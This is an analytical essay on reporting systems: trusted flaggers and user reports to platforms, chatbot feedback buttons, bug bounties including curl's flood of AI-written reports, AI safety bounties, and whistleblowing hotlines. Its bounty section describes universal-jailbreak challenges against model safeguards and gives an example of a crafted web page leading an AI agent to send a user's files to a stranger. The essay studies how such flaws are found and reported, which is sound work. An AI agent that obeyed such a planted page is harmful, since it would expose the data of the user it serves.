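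Trusted flaggers publish their own counts. Point de Contact, a French association against online abuse, became a trusted flagger in March 2025. Its *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) records that it sent 29,640 notices that year and that 97% of the content came down. But 26,543 of the notices went to a single web host, OVHcloud, mostly because criminals were using one image-sharing site on its servers to exchange child abuse material. All of the content reported to OVHcloud came down, compared with 73% of the content reported elsewhere.

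The 97% figure is also poor evidence that giving notices priority works, because the priority rule covers online platforms but not web hosts, and so applied to only 715 of the 29,640 notices. Platforms removed the content in 64% of those 715 cases. Hosts and internet providers, excluding OVHcloud, removed it in 75% of theirs, although they did not have to give the notices priority.

e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* covers another French trusted flagger, which runs a national helpline for young people. It sent 1,946 notices under its trusted status, with very different results from one platform to the next.

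| Who sent the notices, and to whom | Notices | Share acted on or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users to Facebook, January to June 2025 | 653,888 | 19% |
| Trusted flaggers to Facebook, January to June 2025 | 401 | 79% |
| Point de Contact to all services, 2025 | 29,640 | 97% |
| Point de Contact to all services except OVHcloud | 3,097 | 73% |
| Point de Contact to very large platforms | 571 | 58% |
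| e-Enfance to TikTok, 2025 | 1,021 | 83% |
| e-Enfance to Snapchat, 2025 | 227 | 43% |
| e-Enfance to X, 2025 | 65 | 23% |

e-Enfance and TikTok give conflicting figures for the number of notices. e-Enfance says that TikTok removed content in response to 845 of its notices in 2025. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists only 82 reports from all trusted flaggers in the first half of the year, and TikTok's later report lists 120 resulting actions for the second half. TikTok may count several posts reported together as one report, or record some trusted flaggers' notices as ordinary ones.

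### Why "acted on" does not mean "correct"

Facebook often reverses its decisions when people complain about them. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported content on legal grounds complained 6,296 times about its decisions, and Facebook then removed the content in 43% of cases. People whose content it had restricted on such grounds complained 10,141 times, and it restored the content in 41% of cases. The error rate among all notices is probably much lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to complain. But people who had reported content complained only about once for every 84 notices that Facebook rejected, so their complaints provide little evidence about the rest.

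In 96% of the cases where Facebook acted on an ordinary legal notice, it did so because the post broke the company's own rules. A user could therefore be wrong about the law and still get the post removed. Conversely, one trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had reported content it was certain was illegal, and platforms had replied that the content did not violate their terms of service.

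Point de Contact, a trusted flagger, counts content as removed if people in France can no longer reach it, even if the service never replied. Its removal rate would therefore include posts that users had deleted themselves and posts that the service had blocked only in France.

Much of the gap between trusted flaggers and ordinary users may come from differences in the cases they send. Point de Contact received 122,317 reports in 2025, about 49,000 of them through an international network of hotlines. Its four lawyers reviewed 79,691 reports and judged the content illegal in about 57% of them. They notified a service only if the content was still online and was not a matter for a partner hotline abroad. Ordinary users' notices reach Facebook without this screening.

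Trusted flaggers and ordinary users also report different things. Of the 401 trusted-flagger notices to Facebook, 254 were about fraud and scams, and Facebook acted on 87% of those. Defamation was the largest named category among ordinary users' notices, at 29%, and Facebook acted on 16% of those. A reviewer can often recognise a scam from the post itself, but may not be able to tell whether an accusation against a stranger is true.

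Trusted flaggers who work on different problems get different results from the same platform. Facebook removed 70% of the content that Point de Contact reported and 30% of what e-Enfance reported, although both have the same right to priority. Across all services, Point de Contact's removal rate was 99.9% for child protection but only about half for hate speech and other illegal speech. According to a press release from Point de Contact (2026), services often do not regard intimate images of adults shared without consent as "manifestly" illegal.

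Trusted flaggers may still be more accurate on similar cases, since they supply evidence and legal reasoning that most users cannot. Measuring the effect of the trusted status itself would require sending closely matched posts through both channels.

### How much users add to automated detection

Users' legal notices lead to a tiny share of platforms' removals. In the second half of 2025, Facebook took about 1,100 actions on its own initiative for every one that followed a legal notice. In its first report under the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, TikTok said it removed 96.3% of rule-breaking content before any user reported it, according to the trade news site Social Media Today. Over the same six months, users sent TikTok 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech, covering 30,128 separate pieces of content.

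Far more people use the ordinary report button than send legal notices. On Snapchat, in-app reports led to 6.9 million of the 10.5 million enforcement actions worldwide, or about two-thirds. The proportion varies widely by type of content.

| Type of content on Snapchat | User reports | Actions per 100 reports | Share of all actions that followed a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8.2 million | 51 | 73% |
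| Harassment and bullying | 4.5 million | 14 | 98% |
| Hate speech | 907,000 | 37 | 98% |
| False information | 795,000 | 0.7 | 99% |
| Drugs | 521,000 | 50 | 23% |
| Terrorism and violent extremism | 303,000 | 0.7 | 9% |

TikTok relies almost entirely on automated detection to find hate speech, while Snapchat relies almost entirely on user reports. This is probably partly because many Snapchat messages are private, and only the people in a conversation can tell a joke between friends from an insult. The balance between automated detection and user reports also depends on what each company has built its software to find. Snap introduced a tool in late 2025 that looks for terrorism-related user names, and its own detections in that category more than doubled from the first half of the year.

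TikTok's 96.3% therefore covers only hate speech that its software or users caught, so it doesn't measure how much its software can find. Users also had no chance to report posts that TikTok removed before they saw them. Facebook tells the EU that its automated systems have a recall of 52%, meaning they catch about half of the violations they should. YouTube gives 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, figures so different that the platforms may not all be measuring the same thing.

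User reports are most valuable for abuse that automated systems aren't designed to detect. In 2025 e-Enfance sent 321 notices about "fisha" accounts (from French slang for putting someone on display), which people set up to humiliate girls and women by posting their private images or personal details. Software trained to recognise nudity might not flag an ordinary photograph of a pupil, but her classmates would know at once why somebody had posted it.

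Snap's figures also illustrate how far user reports can narrow a search for rare problems. Snap estimates that only about one in 10,000 views on Snapchat contains content that breaks its rules, yet it took about 31 actions for every 100 reports. The comparison is rough because one report can lead to several actions, and several reports can lead to a single action.

### Why people flag, alone and together

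Users who flag content often expect little to come of it. The people interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) were frequently disappointed with the results but still thought flagging was vital. They flagged to protect other people and to express disapproval, and they valued being able to do it anonymously. They seem to find flagging worthwhile in itself, like the online workers who volunteered even when they were sure that somebody else would.

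The same motives can lead people to flag in groups. Some interviewees had been encouraged by others to flag, or had "teamed up" to mass-flag content they considered inappropriate. People can also mass-flag to silence someone whose posts break no rules. One trusted flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues spends part of its time helping people recover credible accounts that platforms took down after others misused the reporting system.

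In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 survey respondents stressed the need to prevent such abuse and wanted platforms to check that each flag comes from a human and does not serve a political agenda. Some also wanted platforms to keep flaggers' identities secret so that the people whose posts they flagged could not retaliate. These wishes conflict, because a platform that checks who is flagging has to collect information that could expose them.

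Article 23 is aimed at people who repeatedly send unfounded notices, so it is hard to use against organised flagging, in which a thousand people might send one notice each. Auditors have also found fault with how platforms apply Article 23. KPMG compared the audits for 2024–25 and reports that content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other subject, especially the articles on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse.

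When several legal notices concern the same post, Facebook makes one decision and applies it to all of them. This offers some protection against mass reporting, since the thousandth notice counts for no more than the first. But if the first reviewer wrongly leaves a dangerous post online, everyone who reports it afterwards gets the same wrong answer unless somebody asks for a new review.

### The unpaid work of trusted flaggers

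A user can flag a post in seconds, but e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on an average report. At that rate, its 1,946 notices would have taken between about 1,900 and 2,400 hours. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed people from seven trusted flaggers, when the EU had 46. Certification alone had taken one of them more than 200 hours, and it brought no dedicated funding. Staff flagged content on top of their other duties, or when someone had time.

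The platforms' forms add to the work. One platform accepted ten links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour. Meta accepted 20, though flaggers had previously been able to send everything in one email. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that a slow form on one platform also benefits the others, because it uses up time the flagger could have spent on them. In volunteer's dilemma terms, these platforms make acting more burdensome for the holders whose notices are most likely to be well founded.

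A trusted flagger that accepts reports from the public can be overwhelmed, like any other recipient of reports. Reports to Point de Contact rose by 186% in 2025 without a comparable increase in staff or funding, and about a third, or roughly 42,000, went unprocessed. Its lawyers handled the most serious cases first and used software to recognise images they had seen before. People whose reports nobody examined may reasonably believe that an expert has dealt with them.

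Money from the platforms could ease the shortage but would make it harder for trusted flaggers to stay independent. Platforms provided 12% of Point de Contact's budget in 2025. X stopped contributing in 2026. It had accounted for much of the content that very large platforms left online after Point de Contact's notices. Point de Contact proposes an EU fund for trusted flaggers, partly funded by DSA fines.

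Fewer people may also be reading the notices that do arrive. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in 2026, according to Social Media Today, possibly because the company is replacing moderators with AI.

### Report buttons in chatbots

None of these figures covers chatbots, which have similar report buttons but require a different response from the company. When a platform removes a post, it protects everyone who has not yet seen it. A chatbot's answer has usually had its effect by the time the user flags it, and few other people will ever see that exact answer. To prevent further bad answers, the company has to change the model, its instructions or its filters, so it could agree with a report and still have no quick way to act on it. The share of chatbot reports acted on would therefore not be comparable with Facebook's 19%.

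Reports about chatbots are also harder to match with one another. On TikTok, users filed almost two reports on average for each piece of content they reported as illegal hate speech. Chatbot users may see the same fault in differently worded replies, so staff can tell how common it is only by grouping reports that describe similar behaviour.

Outside experts would find chatbots hard to monitor because the conversations are private. In Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with Snap 24th March 2026* (2026), Snap said that the Digital Services Act covers only the public part of Snapchat. More than half of e-Enfance's removal requests in 2025 concerned private messages and fell outside the Act, so for those e-Enfance depended on each company's own procedures. A trusted flagger for chatbots could not browse other people's conversations, so, like e-Enfance's helpline, it would have to wait for users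 to report what they had seen.

Reports are also more useful when users say what is wrong. Snap's users choose a category, so Snap can see that reports of sexual content lead to action about 75 times as often as reports of false information. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user disliked the tone, spotted a false statement or received dangerous medical advice, so a company can easily treat every click as a matter of taste, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the company adds categories, it can send reports of possible harm to a person, though each extra question will make some users give up.

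False answers are a familiar fault of chatbots, and reports of them are likely to be the hardest to assess. On Snapchat, reports of false information led to fewer than one action per 100 reports. Snap's rules may cover only a narrow range of falsehoods, so users may have been right more often than Snap took action. A chatbot company that closed every report it could not quickly confirm might discard the few that describe a serious error, because an ordinary reviewer may not be able to confirm an error that only a pharmacist would recognise.

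## Operating records of bug bounties and public reporting of AI flaws

A bug bounty pays for valid reports of flaws but, like a chatbot's thumbs-down button, obliges nobody to look for them. It expects the person reporting to do most of the work of finding out what went wrong, which a user who clicks thumbs-down leaves to the company. Rewards for flaws in Google's open-source software range from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

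The reward gives holders a selfish reason to speak up, as some insiders in Choo and colleagues' work had. But many programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so people can still be put off when many others might report it first.

Rewards also make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a report takes a minute to write, has a 1% chance of being valid and would earn $500 if it were. The sender earns $5 on average for a minute's work. If staff need an hour to check each report, they spend 100 hours for every valid one.

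### From submission to disclosure

The curl project makes free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. It ran a bug bounty from 2019 until early 2026. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's founder, describes how the team handled a report. Payment and disclosure vary between programmes, and Google's rules are one example.

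1. The reporter submits the suspected flaw on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes. Only the reporter and curl's security team can see it.
2. The team, which had seven members in 2025, does the triage. Someone usually replies within an hour. The team quickly dismisses most reports and moves ordinary bugs to a public list.
3. If a report seems to have merit, the team runs any test code that came with it and questions the reporter.
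4. The team and the reporter agree on how severe the flaw is and work out a first fix.
5. In a paid programme, the reporter gets the reward. Google bases the amount on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the software.
6. The organisation tells the public. For its Chrome browser, Google has published reports automatically 14 weeks after closing them as fixed.

Few reports are paid. Meta said in 2025 that its bounty had received about 13,000 submissions that year, of which nearly 800 (about 6%) were valid. At curl, about 15% of reports in 2024 described a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Many of the others still described a real problem, such as a bug with no effect on security or a flaw that someone else had already reported.

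### Whether many eyes find all bugs

Heartbleed is the best-known counterexample to the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It was a flaw in OpenSSL, free encryption software that many websites relied on, and it let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL and anyone could inspect its code, but very few did. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and the flaw did not become public until April 2014, after a Google researcher and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently within weeks of one another. These nearly simultaneous discoveries suggest that the flaw was not especially hard for experts to find if they looked.

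A bounty can persuade more people to look for flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of rewarded flaws was proportional to the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. Some of this association may arise because software with more flaws attracts more researchers.

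Returns soon fell for researchers within a single programme. The chance of finding a kth flaw fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward rose only as k^1.40. The expected payoff, the product of the two, therefore fell as k^−0.45, so at the tenth flaw it was about 35% of what it was at the first. For researchers who moved between programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. Maillart and colleagues infer that each person's particular skills and habits of thought reveal some flaws and then stop being useful on the same software. They therefore advise programmes to recruit new people rather than work harder to keep their best performers.

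New programmes also draw people away from old ones. In the study's simplest model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined. An AI company that relies on a bounty might similarly get a burst of attention for a new model and much less for an older one that people still use.

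The study counts only the flaws that researchers found, so it cannot show how many remained. Curl's record suggests that even heavily examined software can still have many flaws. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg recalls that a first scan by Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one vulnerability, of low severity. By late May, other reports had identified 12 confirmed vulnerabilities for the next release alone. In October, curl brought forward another release to fix 22 vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg rated one of them high severity, the first since 2023.

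### Machine-written reports at curl

During 2025, people began sending curl large numbers of reports that language models had written about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg estimated in his slides that such "slop" made up between 30% and 70% of submissions, but warned that the exact rate was hard to assess. The team tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

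The curl team ended its bug bounty at the start of February 2026. In March it began taking reports through HackerOne again, without paying for them. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report still involved AI, but the invented flaws had practically disappeared.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 a week | About 15% | Yes |
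| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week by September | Below 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% | No |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given | No |
| July 2026 | Channel closed | None | No |
| Third week of October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not given | No |

AI tools were improving over the same period, so the end of payments may not explain the recovery in quality. When Stenberg asked other projects, many reported the same change, including Firefox, which does pay for valid reports. Ending payments did not reduce the number of reports for long. People may still want public credit for finding a flaw, and AI has made the search much less work.

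Google had a different experience with a programme that still paid for reports. In October 2026 it suspended rewards for product flaws in its open-source software, blaming a rise in automated submissions and saying that the vast majority were not valid. It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, adds that Google had warned in March about invented bugs and bugs with little impact. Rewards may have attracted weaker reports than curl was getting, or Google may have applied a stricter standard of validity. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also reorganised its bounty in 2026, into one public scheme and one private one, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

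Results from a scanner that Anthropic runs for open-source projects show the effect of the bar for calling a fault a vulnerability. In November 2026 the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three other cases. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for faults of any kind. The team had also recently become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, so the 11% is not fully comparable with earlier rates.

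Users had never run into many of the faults. They tend to report problems that disrupt what they are doing, whereas an AI model can find faults by trying combinations of settings that nobody would choose in practice. A rise in accurate reports can therefore take up a lot of staff time without preventing much harm.

### When good reports overwhelm the receiver

Staff can close an invented report and move on, but an accurate one requires them to assess the danger, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and prepare a public notice. According to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026, curl received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as in two months in 2024. He was soon spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife raised concerns about his hours.

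Handling vulnerability reports is largely voluntary at curl too. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that open-source projects generally have no legal duty to fix flaws, although some of curl's developers have contracts with paying customers. The team used this freedom in July 2026, when it refused all vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The developers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and no emergency arose, but he acknowledges that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

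Stenberg wrote on 8 August 2026 that curl had received seven reports in the first week of that month, about the usual number, and had confirmed one so far. The team had expected a flood of saved-up reports. Some people may have looked for flaws elsewhere during July. If so, the closure prevented some discoveries in curl and delayed others.

When about ten reports a day arrived in October, the curl team tried sharing the work. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help check and fix them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, while serious ones stay private until there is a fix. An AI company could divide reports the same way if it can quickly tell which ones would be dangerous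 to publish.

### The case for a shared system for AI flaws

Outside researchers who test an AI system may have to break the company's terms of use, and risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting in software security. They propose a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, to make reports easier for companies to reproduce and sort. They also propose that AI companies run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and offer a "safe harbour", a commitment not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it concerns, since a flaw in one company's model may also affect others.

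Unlike paying researchers, protecting them in this way lowers the personal risk of making an honest report without giving anyone a new reason to send a baseless one. However, the proposal draws on experience in software security rather than a trial with AI companies, and it predates the surge in accurate reports at curl. A shared system that made reporting easier would need enough staff to handle the additional reports. A standard form could reduce their work by making duplicate reports easier to spot.

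### What AI safety bounties have found

Most published company results concern "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard with 183 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it and could earn up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

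The public test may have succeeded because it brought in new people, as Maillart and colleagues would predict, but the two safeguards also differed. The prototype had refused too many harmless questions, and Anthropic had made the revised version less restrictive. Anthropic paid only about $15 for each hour of searching in the public test, and most participants earned nothing.

OpenAI has an open bounty programme and a restricted one. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety risks and misuse that could cause real harm, even if the problem isn't a conventional security flaw. The restricted programme covers biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak worked on all five test questions. OpenAI invited vetted specialists and accepted applications from others. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into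 a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

Participants in the biological programme had to keep all findings confidential. Secrecy is sensible when a report might help someone make a weapon, but it also prevents other developers from learning about a weakness their models may share. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in either programme or how many valid reports they made. The higher reward could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or just that OpenAI wanted more people to try.

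Google's AI bounty, which opened as a separate programme in October 2025, pays for security flaws and some kinds of abuse but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Google asks people to report those through the feedback buttons in its products. It argues that fixing them requires studying trends across many reports, which is hard to combine with paying quickly for individual ones.

### Which AI harms suit a bounty

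Bounties work best for a harm that staff can reproduce and trace to a particular product. If a crafted web page makes an AI agent send a user's files to a stranger, the reporter can supply the page and the company can watch the agent do it. The company can then try a fix and repeat the test. The harm is clear enough that the reporter and the company are unlikely to disagree for long about whether the report deserves payment.

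A fault is harder to reproduce when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Organisers of a programme for such faults have to specify how often a failure must occur to count, and reviewers have to make enough attempts to detect a failure at that rate before rejecting a report.

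Companies also need to decide what a fix would be. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security hole, which needs closing, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature that the company usually keeps while trying to limit large-scale misuse. For example, a chatbot that writes persuasive letters can also write them for fraudsters, so the company would learn little from a sample letter. A report showing how to make the chatbot send thousands of letters unnoticed would merit a bounty more.

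Statistical harms suit bounties only if outsiders can run enough tests. To detect reliably that a hiring tool selects 12% of one group and 10% of another, a researcher would need results for nearly 4,000 applicants in each group, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. In 2021 Twitter dealt with this by releasing the code and model it had used to crop photographs, and it offered prizes for evidence of bias. The winner showed that the model favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Most companies probably won't release a commercial model for this purpose, but they could let researchers test it many times.

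A bounty is a poor way to find harms that develop slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. There may be no single conversation that breaks a rule, and the company cannot check the report by reproducing months of the user's experience. Following a sample of users over time would provide better evidence.

Outsiders cannot find some problems by testing a model. If managers drop a safety evaluation or hide a bad result, the released model may behave normally for everyone who tries it. The people who could report this are employees, who may risk their jobs by doing so.

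## Whistleblowing hotlines, surveys of witnesses, and AI companies

It is hard to measure how often employees risk their jobs to report a problem, because each method leaves out a different group of people. Hotline operators count the reports they receive, fraud investigators count the cases that were discovered, and researchers ask employees what they have seen and whether they reported it.

### Hotline records

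NAVEX sells software for handling internal reports and publishes yearly figures from its customers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record.

A high rate could mean more misconduct or more willingness to report it. The rate also depends on what an organisation logs. Organisations that recorded emails and conversations with managers as well as hotline calls and web forms had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06 for those that recorded only calls and web forms. NAVEX excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company whose staff are too frightened to report anything would not appear.

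Investigators substantiated a median of 44% of allegations, meaning they found them at least partly correct. This resembles precision, but the calculation leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If an organisation received 300 allegations, closed 100 for that reason and confirmed 88 of the other 200, its substantiation rate would be 44%, although only 29% of all the allegations were confirmed. The employer also decides what counts as confirmed. The middle 80% of organisations had rates from 8% to 83%, which probably reflects differences in both how they investigate and how accurate their employees are.

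At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, gives 56%. NAVEX's median substantiation rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. Even so, an organisation that matched these medians and ignored anonymous reports would lose about 45% of its substantiated reports.

Anonymous reports may be harder to confirm because investigators cannot easily ask the reporter questions. Only 31% of anonymous reporters went back into the system to follow up. Anonymous reports also tend to cover different subjects from named ones, as these figures for all organisations combined show.

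| Subject of report | Share of all reports | Share made anonymously | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 8% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% |

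Most people who report a data breach give their names, and investigators can often check the facts in computer logs. Discrimination is harder to prove, and 40% of people who report it stay anonymous. Named reports would therefore be substantiated more often even if anonymous reporters were just as accurate on every subject.

The low rate for retaliation is especially hard to interpret. To confirm retaliation, investigators must establish why a manager demoted or dismissed someone, and the manager can usually offer another reason. NAVEX warns that few retaliation reports do not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation. Someone just punished for using the hotline has little reason to trust it again.

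An AI company with a similar hotline would find safety concerns among many complaints about colleagues and managers, since workplace conduct accounts for 48% of all reports. It would need to handle urgent safety concerns separately, because the median case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and a company could release a model in that time.

### Fraud that came to light

Case files record proven misconduct and how someone discovered it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds that its members investigated. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers another 32%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about a quarter of the frauds.

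These figures support giving many people the power to report, but they include only detected frauds. If an equal number went undetected, tips would have exposed about a fifth of all frauds. The files also leave out tips about innocent people, so they cannot show how often tips are right.

The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Colleagues may have noticed something sooner, since 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. But investigators identified these signs after they knew who was guilty. Many honest people also skip their holidays, so an employee who reported everyone who did would nearly always be wrong.

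In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*, the median fraud cost $100,000 and lasted 12 months at organisations with a hotline, compared with $200,000 and 18 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines probably have better financial controls too, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. These cases were unusually prominent, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to someone who reports a false expense claim.

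### Employees who saw something

Surveys can reach people who saw misconduct and kept quiet. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Oelrich's averages imply that employees reported about 42% of the 233 suspected cases in the analysis.

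If three people witness the same fraud and each independently has a 42% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. But they may all fear the same manager, and then extra witnesses would help less.

Employees who had not suspected a crime imagined one and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), averaging 3.35. Oelrich scored real witnesses 5 if they had reported and 1 if they had not, which gave an average of 2.70. This suggests that people overestimate their readiness to report, but the comparison is rough because the two groups were different people and the real witnesses, who had already made a choice, had no equivalent of "undecided".

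Oelrich concludes that people also underestimate how much the fear of retaliation would affect them. Among real witnesses, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 0.32 in the reporting score, or about 8 percentage points in the chance of reporting. In the imagined cases, the drop was only 0.08. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since real witnesses could only score 1 or 5. When Oelrich kept only the most definite answers to the imagined case, fear had nearly the same effect in both groups.

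Training, a code of conduct and other compliance measures were associated with more reporting, but did not reduce fear of retaliation. A company that asks staff whether they would report a safety problem should therefore expect overly optimistic answers, particularly if it has done nothing about that fear.

The survey is a limited measure of retaliation because it asked only about respondents' current company, which left out anyone who had reported a crime at a company and then lost their job there. It also asked what witnesses had feared before deciding whether to report, not what happened to them afterwards. Finding whistleblowers by other means is slow. Oelrich mentions a research team that took four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

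### Paying for tips

The SEC's whistleblower programme offers much larger rewards than most bug bounties. It pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. According to the SEC, the programme awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and the end of September 2024.

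The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the next year's results. The total number of tips for 2024 comes from Voronoi, a data visualisation site, and the value of that year's awards comes from *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a summary by the law firm Outten & Golden.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | From two people | From everyone else | Awards granted |
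|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nearly 25,000 | More than 14,000 | About 11,000 | About $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | More than $60 million |

In 2025, two people sent 44% of all tips, or about 16 a day each. An agency that measured misconduct by the number of tips would have given these two almost as much weight as everyone else combined.

Awards fell by about three-quarters between the two years, but tips from everyone else rose by roughly a third. Rewards may still be effective, because the legal right to 10% to 30% did not change, and people considering a tip in 2025 may have been thinking of the huge awards of earlier years. Cases also take a long time. The SEC paid out about $170 million in fiscal 2025, far more than it awarded that year, because it was still paying earlier awards.

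Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that advocates for whistleblowers expect lower awards to reduce tips eventually. Whistleblower Network News also cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that rewards increase the number of reports. Comparisons between industries provide better evidence. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but the result fits the laboratory finding that insiders with something to gain are not deterred by the presence of another insider.

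The programme's data are much less useful for estimating precision, the share of tips that are right. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people, about one for every 300 tips, excluding tips from the two most prolific senders. That ratio is a poor estimate of precision because most awards relate to tips from earlier years, and an accurate tip earns nothing if the SEC doesn't pursue it or collects only a small penalty. The SEC also denied awards to 275 people that year, but some of them may have sent accurate tips that its staff did not use.

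Two of the SEC's rules address problems with optional reporting. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long to report, which gives people a reason not to leave the report to someone else. It did this eight times in 2025. It can also ban anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five people that year. But that rule applies to claims for money, so it does not by itself stop people from sending thousands of poor tips.

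### Whether colleagues back the person who reports

A whistleblower often needs other people to confirm the story. In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), Ari Ercole of the University of Cambridge argues that colleagues determine the outcome of most whistleblowing cases in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and that three decades of reform have largely ignored them. Ercole models a whistleblower, a group of colleagues, and the managers of an NHS trust, the organisation that runs a hospital.

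After someone reports a problem, each colleague forms a slightly different impression of how serious it is. Without knowing what the others will do, each decides whether to support the report or stay out of it. Managers uphold the report only if the share of colleagues who support it reaches a threshold, s. The model then gives the minimum level of seriousness at which a colleague is willing to speak up.

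1. If managers uphold the report, a supporter gains credit worth B × θ, where θ is the seriousness of the problem. The supporter also loses k in time and friction, and h from having their own conduct examined when they give evidence.
2. If managers reject the report, a supporter ends up worse off by D than a colleague who stayed out of it. D includes damage to the supporter's reputation and any favour that managers show to those who kept quiet.
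3. A colleague exactly at the borderline has no idea whether most others think the problem more or less serious than they do. Every level of support seems equally likely, so the chance that support reaches s is 1 − s.
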